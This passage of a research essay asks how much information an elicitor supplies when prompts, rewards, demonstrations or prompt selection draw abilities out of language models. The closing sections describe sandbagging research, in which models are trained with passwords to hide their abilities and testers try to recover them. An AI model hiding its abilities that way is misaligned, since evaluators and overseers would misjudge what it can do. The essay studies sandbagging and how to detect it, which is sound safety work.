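This upper limit is high because most of the scores repeat information the elicitor has already supplied. When the elicitor checks attempts against a fixed answer key, the scores cannot contain more information than the key. Suppose the model starts out giving every correct GSM8K answer a probability of 76%. Each answer then takes about 0.4 bits to specify, and the key to all 7,500 problems takes about 3,000 bits. If the model is instead almost certain of 76% of the correct answers and gives each of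 the others a probability of 1%, the key takes about 12,000 bits. Repeated information may still help training, because the model does not retain everything from earlier attempts, but it does not add to what the elicitor has supplied.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the puzzle this creates. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of word fragments and earn a single score. Rewards can still teach a model arbitrary facts, but they do it extremely slowly unless the model already succeeds fairly often. For example, a model guessing random four-digit numbers that it has never seen is right about once in 10,000 attempts. Its scores are nearly always zero, so 90,000 of them carry only about 130 bits, enough to teach it ten numbers. This arithmetic doesn't support the stronger conclusion, which some people draw, that reinforcement learning can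 only bring out what a model already has.

### Training on a single problem

If a reward mostly repeats what the answer key contains, a very short key might be enough to raise a model's score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on one problem. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score.

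In another problem that worked equally well, the task is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The answer in the key is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model gave 12.8 in about one attempt in 16, so the answer carries 4 bits. Training reached its best score after 1,860 steps of 1,024 attempts each. The resulting 1.9 million scores all depend on that one answer, so together they supply 4 bits.

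The elicitor also supplied the wording of the problem, roughly 300 bits, and chose which of the 1,209 problems to use, about 10 bits. Wang and colleagues ranked the problems by first training on all of them, but the choice hardly mattered, because most of the problems they tried improved the score by around 30 points or more.

Much of the improvement didn't depend on the right answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced 12.8 with 929725, which the model almost never produces, the score still rose to 64.4%. It rose to 63.4% when they removed the reward and trained the model only to vary its choice of words. So the 4 bits account for only about 10 of the 38 points. Part of the rest came from correcting the form of the answers. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated the same meaningless word and never gave a final answer.

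The timing also suggests that the model was not gaining new mathematical information. Within 100 steps it solved the training problem almost every time, so its later scores on that problem were nearly all predictable. Yet in training on one of the problems, its average over six tests still rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded each attempt with a 1 or 0 at random, so the rewards contained no information about the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when trained with correct rewards and 24.1 when rewarded for matching a wrong answer.

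They traced much of this to the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect, raising its score by 15 points without training. The same sentence lowered the score of a small Llama model by 28.6 points, and random rewards generally did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

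Shao and colleagues attribute the tendency of random rewards to favour one habit over another to clipping, the part of their training algorithm that discards any portion of an update that would change a word's probability too much. They derive that, when rewards are random, clipping on balance reinforces whatever the model already tends to write. Without clipping, the model's score rose or fell by chance between runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation: a strong model makes few mistakes that random rewards could reinforce.

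Other researchers question whether training improved the models much. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers of this kind measured the untrained models badly and so set the starting score too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. With the higher score, the gain from random rewards shrinks to about 6 points and the gain from correct rewards to about 14. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, supports this criticism by reporting that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards.

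The most serious objection is that the model may have seen the test problems during training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which made this argument, also found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but not an instruction-tuned Llama. Shao and colleagues' results also support the objection. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data cutoff, rewards unrelated to correctness changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

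If the model had memorised solutions, the count of supplied bits would be the same, but the elicitor might have drawn out those solutions rather than an ability to do mathematics.

### Random rewards on problems nobody has seen

In September 2026, Mao and colleagues reported gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They also proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, given the question and the training so far. Their argument is that replacing the answer key would not change the training run, because no training decision uses the key.

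They applied random and correct rewards to snapshots of OLMo-2 from its original training. Early on, neither helped. Near the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% to 82% on average, while random rewards added only 4 points. Soon after training moved to a more selective set of texts, random rewards added 27 points to a starting score of 13.5%. This effect was unstable. Across 12 snapshots from that later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points in only three.

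In another experiment, Mao and colleagues tested whether the gain from training depends only on how many mistakes get rewarded. They trained two snapshots on identical attempts with identical random scores. When the later snapshot had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both were rewarded for the same number of mistakes, so something else about the model must matter too.

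The elicitor still supplied the text of the prompts. When Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random word fragments but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A general request for mathematics with a certain form of answer was apparently enough to raise accuracy.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute over random rewards as unresolved because the studies differ in their models, prompts and training settings. At the least, a large gain after reinforcement learning is not evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards.

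### Choosing among attempts and among runs

Some of the most impressive scores from random rewards depend on the elicitor picking the best run afterwards. When the later OLMo-2 snapshot trained on the earlier one's attempts, its score rose by an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, to 18%. The best run reached 80%. The elicitor needs the correct answers to find that run, so the proof no longer applies to it. Picking one run out of 16 takes 4 bits, and the best run scored 62 points above the average.

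An elicitor who collects k answers to each question and submits the best one supplies up to log₂ k bits per question. The elicitor supplies less when several answers are correct, because any of them will do. If a share p of the answers is correct, picking a correct one supplies −log₂ p bits, so picking one when 4 of 16 answers are correct supplies 2 bits.

These amounts grow with the number of questions, even if they look small beside a prompt. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so choosing from 16 attempts at each could supply 5,276 bits. That is about 25 times the size of the 13-parameter update, which stays at 208 bits regardless of how many questions the model answers.

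The count is different when a program does the choosing. If a 2,000-bit script can check any answer without access to the correct one, the elicitor has supplied at most 2,000 bits, even for a million questions. This is possible for tasks such as formal proofs, where software can verify a new solution. If the script instead compares each attempt with an answer key, the bits in the key also count, and their number grows with the number of questions.

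### Asking whether the model could already reach the behaviour

Li and Liu draw the line between unlocking and teaching without counting bits, at what the model could practically produce before training. They call the behaviours within reach, given a certain budget for sampling and search, the model's accessible support, and they distinguish four situations:

- The model already produces the behaviour in ordinary use, and training makes it more dependable.
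- The model produces it rarely, but it turns up if someone samples enough attempts.
- The behaviour requires a series of unlikely steps, which ordinary sampling almost never completes. Reaching it takes something more, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools.
- The model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so there is nothing to reinforce, and it needs new information or a different kind of training.

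The second case is easy to mistake for teaching because the improvement can be sudden. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the optimal model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescaled, where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1% and earns a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0. The right answer's probability rises to 13% with β at 0.2 and to 96% with β at 0.1. The model's score would rise sharply, even though a few thousand answers sampled before training would very likely have included the right one.

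This argument is strongest when the penalty is strong, but Wang and colleagues set β to only 0.001, and Morris and colleagues used no penalty on GSM8K. The training method itself kept their models close to their old behaviour, because it can reinforce only what the model happens to produce.

Li and Liu acknowledge that the boundary depends on the budget. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% in 16 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and over 99% in 5,000. The same ability can therefore be out of reach for a tester who makes 16 attempts but within reach for one who makes 5,000. A budget of k attempts lets the tester supply up to log₂ k bits per question by selecting among the attempts, so choosing a budget is like choosing a threshold for supplied bits.

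Checking partial work can let a model complete tasks it would otherwise almost never complete. A task of 20 steps, each with a 50% chance of going right, succeeds about once in a million complete attempts. If the elicitor can check each step before the model goes on, the model needs only about 40 tries at individual steps to finish the task. These checks supply about 1 bit of information per step.

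By this criterion, the TinyLoRA result is clearly unlocking, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already solved at least three quarters of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt. The OLMo-2 snapshot that went from 2.5% to 82% with correct rewards is harder to classify. It might have had a small chance of solving almost any of the problems, in which case a hundred attempts at each would have revealed most of the ability. Or it might have reliably solved one problem in 40 and had no chance with the others. Both cases give the same average score, so to tell them apart the tester has to sample each problem many times before training.

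The criterion gives the wrong answer when a model can succeed by guessing. A model that has never seen a list pairing names with four-digit numbers has a probability of over 99% of producing the right number for a given name in 50,000 guesses. With that many guesses allowed, the number lies within the accessible support, so rewarding the correct guess would count as unlocking. The bit count assigns all 13.3 bits to the elicitor, who knew which guess was right. A tester who uses accessible support therefore needs to compare the model's success rate with a random guesser's.

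## Counting the information in prompts and demonstrations

An elicitor who only writes a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the whole contribution is there to read. It is still easy to miscount, because a prompt has three sizes:

- The raw length is the size of the text as a file, at 8 bits per character.
- The code length is the size of the text after compression with the model, as in the programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues.
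- The relevant information is what the prompt tells the model about the right answers.

Suppose a model has to multiply 4,997 by 5,003. The product is 5,000² − 3², or 24,999,991. Without help, the model gives this answer a probability of 1 in 64, so specifying the answer takes 6 bits. The elicitor tries three prompts, and the table gives invented figures for each. The fourth column shows what happens if the elicitor instead uses a prompt of the same kind written for a different problem.

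| Prompt | Raw length | Code length | Right answer, another problem's prompt | Right answer, this prompt | Relevant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step." | 152 bits | 10 bits | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 | 0 bits |
| "Use the difference of two squares." | 272 bits | 16 bits | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2 | 3 bits |
| "It equals 5000^2 - 3^2." | 184 bits | 20 bits | 1 in 64 | almost 1 | 6 bits |

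The relevant information is log₂ of the ratio between the two probabilities. "Think step by step" makes the right answer eight times as likely, but the elicitor would have written the same words for any problem, so they carry no information about this one. The gain comes from the model's own working. Naming the method supplies 3 bits, and giving the first half of the solution supplies all 6 missing bits. Ranking these two hints by length would reverse the order, because the name of the method is longer than the half solution.

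The comparison gives only a rough estimate, because a hint for the wrong problem may mislead the model and make the right hint look more informative than it is.

The code length is the safe choice for b in the subtraction C − b, but it can be much larger than the relevant information. The difference matters most when the elicitor writes a new prompt for every question. On 1,000 problems, "Think step by step" still takes only 10 bits, since the elicitor needs to send it only once. A half solution for each problem would take 20,000 bits in total, of which 6,000 would be relevant.

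### What worked examples supply

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's demonstrations with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Demonstrations with random labels were still much better than none. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations.

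Replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones can increase the prompt's code length even though it removes information about the task. Suppose a model already assigns 90% probability to each correct label. Encoding sixteen correct labels then takes about 2.4 bits. If the labels are instead chosen by coin toss and half are wrong, encoding them takes about 28 bits, unless the model adjusts its predictions along the way. A tester who looked only at code length would conclude that the random labels supplied more than ten times as much information.

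Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. When they removed the pairing of inputs with labels, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. So the demonstrations helped mainly by showing the kind of input text, the allowed labels and the format of the answer. The paper calls this "task location", an earlier term meaning that demonstrations help a model find a task it learned in pre-training.

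Some results differ from the averages. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also right half the time in a two-class task, and when every label was wrong, one model's classification performance fell by nearly 10%.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning it. They tested recognition by using random labels, and learning by removing all description of the task and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, reassigned for each prompt. Accuracy with random labels stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of demonstrations, while accuracy with symbols rose with both. With 16 demonstrations, two of the largest models did as well with symbols as with ordinary labels.

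This is weaker evidence of teaching than it sounds. Specifying which of two symbols stands for which class takes only 1 bit, and with three symbols and three classes it takes 2.6 bits. The demonstrations also have to show what the classes are, but the model may already be able to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones and need only the new names. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar view from theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proving that if the pre-training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, a model can pick up one of them from a few demonstrations, more by identifying the task than by learning it.

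### Demonstrations in newer models

Swapping the labels is a harder test, because the model has to act against what it already knows. An elicitor needs only 1 bit to say that "positive" and "negative" are swapped. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tried to convey the swap through demonstrations to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly. With eight swapped examples, its answers matched the swapped labels 52.6% of the time and the ordinary ones 47.4%, about what guessing would give.

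If the ordinary label has a 90% probability, each swapped label takes 3.3 bits to specify, so eight of them take about 27. The model received far more than the 1 bit it needed and still did not switch reliably. One reason may be that the prompt also told it to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicted the examples.

Other results suggest that the difficulty depends on the task and the number of examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models learned swapped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt swapped labels than to adopt a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning handled swapped labels much better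 than prompting did. A model's failure to follow demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that it could not learn the rule from the same data in another way, such as fine-tuning.

Demonstrations can also hide an ability. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small open models descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" and asked whether each fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models preferred "dog" for at most 12% of the dog descriptions, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog" and zero when all eight were "cat".

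The models could still tell dogs from cats. In one model, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, though later layers then replaced it. The labels in the prompt seem to act as a list of permitted answers. When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

In mathematics, worked examples have lost much of their value for post-trained models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) noticed that common test software took the last number in a model's output as its answer, but models given no examples often put the answer in a box and then kept writing. Once they corrected the scoring, stronger models such as the Qwen2.5 series did about as well or better with no examples, given only an instruction to reason step by step.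 Shuffling the words of the examples or replacing half of them with "XXX" did little harm in most cases. The examples had mainly taught the models where to put the answer. Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from examples even with corrected scoring.

Showing a reasoning model long, correct solutions to similar problems can make it less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models example solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell by about 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. The models sometimes copied steps that did not apply to the new problem. The prompts contained thousands of words of sound mathematics, so the elicitor had supplied a lot of information as measured by raw length or code length.

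Base models, which have had no post-training, still depend on examples. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, the quality and length of the examples can substantially change base models' scores, and examples with longer solutions generally helped on MATH-500. A base model is less likely than a post-trained one to follow a question with a careful answer, so the examples supply more information.

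### What a description is worth in demonstrations

An elicitor can describe a task instead of demonstrating it. *How Many Data Points Is A Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) compared fine-tuning with and without a task-specific prompt and found that the prompt was often worth hundreds of training examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) defines a similar measure for prompts. If a description and n demonstrations give the same error as m demonstrations alone, the description is worth m − n demonstrations.

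The number of demonstrations a description is worth can be calculated for a simple task in which each output is a weighted sum of five inputs plus noise, and the learner has to estimate the weights. A description supplies an estimate of each weight. If the estimates are typically within 0.1 of the true values, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations to an ideal learner that has seen none. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task, it is worth only 4.7.

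Counting bits would not reveal this difference, because by the paper's formulas the reliable description carries 24.9 bits about the weights and the unreliable one about 22. The learner cannot tell whether the unreliable description is wrong in this case, so it has to hedge. Its expected squared error is 50 with no help, 0.05 with the reliable description and 9.5 with the unreliable one. Demonstrations let the learner check the description, and after 100 of them the unreliable description is worth a further 83.5 demonstrations.

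Language models did not always use the information in a description. Nguyen and colleagues told the models how precise and reliable the description in the prompt was. Without reasoning, all the models used a very precise description far less than an ideal learner would. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal learner's error, even though the prompt contained the same bits.

### Choosing a prompt with the answers in hand

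Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, suggest that prompts also seem to be worth so many examples because researchers often use many examples to choose them. A prompt's wording does not show how it was chosen. "Think step by step" carries no information about a test if the elicitor always uses it. But if the elicitor tried 1,024 phrases on the test and kept the one that scored best, the same words can carry up to 10 bits about the answers.

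As with the search for a short program, testers don't have to add these 10 bits to the prompt's code length. The bits matter when a tester has judged a prompt harmless because it sounds general.

The ten bits supplied by choosing the best of 1,024 prompts can raise the score on a small test. If a model guesses on 100 four-option questions, and each prompt produces a different set of guesses, the best prompt will score about 39%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. With 10,000 questions, the best will score only about 26.4%.

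Perez and colleagues measured how prompt selection affects scores on LAMA, a test of factual recall with items such as "The birthplace of Dante was". LAMA covers 41 kinds of fact, and they had up to 16 prompts for each. They gave nine models five solved examples at a time. Prompts chosen for their accuracy on held-out facts scored 5 to 7 points higher than prompts chosen using only the five examples. One of the two methods for choosing from five examples, taking the prompt with the shortest prequential code length, did little better than picking at random.

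The paper concludes that earlier work had greatly overestimated how well language models learn from a few examples. That is right about what someone with only five examples could achieve, but it does not follow that the elicitor supplied the extra facts that better prompts brought out. Choosing one of 16 prompts supplies at most 4 bits for each kind of fact. With about 20,000 candidate words, specifying an answer the model has no information about can take 14.3 bits. The choice of prompt could not supply even one such answer, so the model must already have had most of the information.

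This kind of selection is still normal practice. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes choosing the examples for its standard reasoning tests because they produced strong results across several models. Choosing one set out of 32 would supply at most 5 bits of information, which is too few to explain a large gain on a long test.

### Clever Hans and the questioner who knows

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually succeeded only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners unknowingly tensed slightly while they waited and relaxed at the right number of taps, and the horse stopped when they relaxed. If the answer is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 16, the timing of that movement supplies all 4 bits needed to identify the answer.

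The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has made the same point about language models. When a person who knows the answer keeps prompting a model until it gives that answer, the model may only be guessing, and the person deserves the credit.

Suppose a tester says "try again" whenever a model gets a four-option question wrong, and the model guesses without repeating itself. It will always end up with the right answer. The tester's first reaction carries 0.81 bits on average, because the guess is right a quarter of the time. The second carries 0.92 bits and is needed in three quarters of cases. The third carries 1 bit and is needed in half of them. The total is

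0.81 + 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 bits,

which is exactly what it takes to name one of four options. Over 1,000 questions the tester supplies 2,000 bits, as much as the whole answer key, in a conversation that never mentions an answer. Silence counts too, since the model's final answer stands only because the tester did not object.

Following up only on wrong answers is similar to submitting the best of several sampled answers, but it is easier to overlook because each follow-up looks like ordinary encouragement. Evaluators can avoid this selection by sending the same follow-up after every answer, right or wrong, and scoring only the last answer, so that any improvement comes from the model correcting itself.

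### Texts that a shorter prompt can produce

One practical test already compares what the elicitor puts in with what the model gives back. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, wanted a way to decide whether a model has memorised a text from its training data, for example in a copyright dispute. It isn't enough that some prompt produces the text, because the prompt might contain the text and an instruction to repeat it. They therefore count a text as memorised only if a shorter prompt produces it exactly. Their adversarial compression ratio is

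ratio = number of tokens in the text ÷ number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it,

when the model always chooses its most probable next token. In their experiments, a ratio above 1 counts as memorisation.

In one example, the researchers asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quotation and searched for extra tokens that would make it give a particular 16-word one. Two tokens, "Iron" and "imper", were enough, and the second begins the quotation's first word, "Imperfection". The ratio is therefore at least 8. The request for a famous quotation does not count toward the prompt, but including its roughly six tokens would still give a ratio of about 2.

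The test gave sensible results on texts whose history was known. By this standard, Pythia-1.4B had memorised 47% of 100 famous quotations and 11% of paraphrases of them. The researchers found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random strings, or for sentences from news articles published after the model was trained.

The ratio has the same weakness as the answer key to a very simple test, because a long text may contain little information. The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" produces thousands of tokens and so has a huge ratio, but a model can count without having memorised the list. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention this case but set it aside because they are mainly interested in creative works.

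Tokens on the two sides of the ratio can also carry different amounts of information. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen token supplies up to 15 bits. An ordinary English sentence of 20 tokens may have about 85 characters, or 85 bits at 1 bit per character. Six freely chosen tokens can carry 90 bits, enough to specify the sentence to a suitable model that had never seen it, and the ratio would be 3.3 (20/6). The results on later news articles suggest that this does not happen with the models tested. A stricter threshold would still be safer. The paper considers one based on how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, and far fewer texts count as memorised under it.

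As with short programs, failing to find a short prompt does little to show that none exists. The test also requires an exact copy, so it would be little help in judging whether a model knows how to do something, because a working method can take many forms.

### Limits on what a prompt can teach

If prompts could only bring out abilities that a model already had, there would be no need to count their bits. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a theoretical argument for something close to this. The argument concerns attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position in a text draw on other positions. Attention is carried out by units called heads. At each position, a head divides its attention among the tokens and outputs an average weighted by those shares.

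A prompt placed before the question can take some of the attention for itself. It cannot change how the head divides the rest:

new share of a question token = old share × (1 − share taken by the prompt).

If three tokens of the question had 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention, and the prompt takes half of the total, they are left with 30%, 15% and 5%. The most important token remains the most important. If a is the share taken by a one-token prompt, the head's new output is

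a × (a fixed vector that depends on the prompt) + (1 − a) × (the old output).

The prompt therefore pushes the output in a direction that does not depend on the question. Fine-tuning can change the attention itself.

The result covers both text prompts and prefixes, which are trained lists of numbers that take the place of prompt text in every layer. Prefixes are at least as powerful as text prompts, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to text prompts. Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a trained prefix its accuracy was 0%. When they trained a network on a mix of four tasks, a prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy.

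A prefix could also combine skills. With a prefix, a deeper network that had learned to sort digits and to add one to them could do both in succession with 93% accuracy, although it had not been trained on the combination. It reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. In a smaller network trained in the same way, a LoRA correction learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. At equal precision, the two elicitors had the same number of bits, so a bit count alone could not have predicted which would succeed.

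The formula for attention is exact only where the prompt has not yet changed the head's inputs from the question, as in the first layer. By the second layer, the prompt has changed those inputs, so the division of attention can change too. The researchers show that a prompt has less control through this effect than fine-tuning has, but their claim that deep networks cannot learn new tasks this way rests mainly on small experiments. They say that the results may not carry over fully to large language models, which learn far more varied skills in pre-training, and that a prompt placed after the question may behave differently.

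The limits also depend on the weights. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one trained vector fixes the reply to every possible one-token question, by storing all the replies in a table. Qiu and colleagues built another exception, a transformer that can run any program written in its prompt. Even for models with ordinary weights, the theorem allows a prompt to supply an answer, since a push in a fixed direction may be enough to make a model output 57 whatever the question.

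## Experiments on models whose hidden abilities are known in advance

Petrov and colleagues could tell that a prefix had selected a skill without teaching it, because they had trained the small networks themselves and knew what they had learned. Nobody knows this about a large commercial model, and counting the supplied bits isn't enough to make up for that. Suppose supplying 500 bits raises a model's score on some task from 5% to 60%. To conclude that the model already had the ability, a tester has to know that 500 bits is a typical amount for unlocking such an ability and too little for teaching it. Testers can learn this only from cases where they already know whether the model had the ability.

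In one experiment, researchers taught a model a prerequisite skill in advance. In others, they have hidden a model's existing abilities, tested for facts that the elicitor's data cannot contain, or kept knowledge out of a model's training.

### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built "password-locked" models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which gives no hint about any answer. The score with the password therefore measures what the model can do by itself. Most of the prompts used to train the poor answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would answer well only when given the right one.

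This design rests on an informal version of the credit rule. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it provides the ability itself. When testing whether a model can translate French words, for example, the prompt may tell it to act as a professional translator but may not include a French-English dictionary.

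The researchers password-locked models on five tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test covering 57 subjects), and a toy task of applying made-up functions to short lists of numbers. They then tried to restore the hidden performance without the password.

On the tasks that need a long answer, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. MMLU took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer is more informative than a multiple-choice letter and harder to memorise. The two results may be quite close when measured in bits. If a 300-token solution takes 1 bit per token to encode, it supplies 300 bits, while 250 multiple-choice answers at 2 bits each supply 500.

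The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed it but usually fell well short of their performance with the password, however many examples they received. An elicitor can therefore supply many bits and still fail to elicit an ability the model is known to have.

### Demonstrations of one task that unlock another

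Greenblatt and colleagues also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations from only one of the two. Performance on the other usually recovered too. In related tests, training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, although results on MMLU varied by subject. Training on one subject often restored performance on others even when each had its own password. Mathematics solutions contain very little information about how to write a particular program, so the recovered programming ability must have come almost entirely from the model.

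Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found a limit to this carry-over between tasks. (Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test.) They locked versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights on some test tasks and not on others. One correct demonstration of a locked task always restored full performance on it, but demonstrations of tasks that were not locked did not help. Training on one task may unlock another only if the first is also locked, since only examples from a locked task counteract the lock.

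A single demonstration sometimes also raised the scores of models that nobody had locked. One example is too little to teach much, so it probably unlocked something these models could already do, perhaps using the right answer format. A sharp rise after one example is therefore better evidence that a model already had the ability than that someone hid it on purpose.

### Where rewards fall short

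An elicitor without good demonstrations may still be able to recognise good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with several forms of reinforcement learning. In one, the locked model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and was trained on the best 64 from each round. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs, as long as the initial visible performance was good enough.

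Reinforcement learning worked less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model, because it produced almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Imitating a source of random tokens left nothing to reward. Fine-tuning the locked model first on a few demonstrations of middling quality made reinforcement learning much more effective.

These failures are a problem for Li and Liu's criterion, which depends on whether a model could practically produce the behaviour before training. A tester who sampled the locked mathematics model with ordinary prompts might see almost no correct answers and conclude that the ability was out of reach, even though adding the password would bring it out at once. A tester using the criterion reaches the right verdict only if their search happens to include the right prompt.

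### How the method of hiding changes the cost

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more ways of recovering hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning could work but activation steering failed. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. The 2026 paper found that a different steering operation, applied to selected parts of the network, matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It also reports success on programming in three models specialised in code. A tester who counts supplied bits would have to include any values the elicitor writes into the network's activity.

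*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that whether prompting or fine-tuning worked better depended on how the ability was hidden. It compares a password-locked Mistral model with one altered by circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. Five worked examples in the prompt brought the password-locked model to 57.8% accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights reached only 28.2% on average. Fine-tuning worked better on the circuit-broken model, reaching 58.4% compared with 26.8% for the examples.

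A tester who tried only one method would have badly underestimated one of the two models. The weak fine-tuning result also contrasts with the 2024 results, where single demonstrations were enough. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that such results depend on both how well the model is locked and the elicitation method. Testing a model whose hidden ability is known therefore shows how much information one method needs to open one kind of lock, and other combinations may need very different amounts.

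### Facts that the training data could not have supplied

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to avoid estimating bits. They asked whether unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, removes that knowledge or only makes it harder to reach.

The test works as follows:

1. Choose facts that the original model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
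2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Ask it about V.

If it now answers the questions about V, the answers cannot have come from T. In the notation used earlier, with W for the unlearned weights,

I(V; W, T) = I(V; T) + I(V; W | T).

The choice of facts makes the first term on the right practically zero, so any information about V comes from the weights. This holds however large T is, so nobody has to count it.

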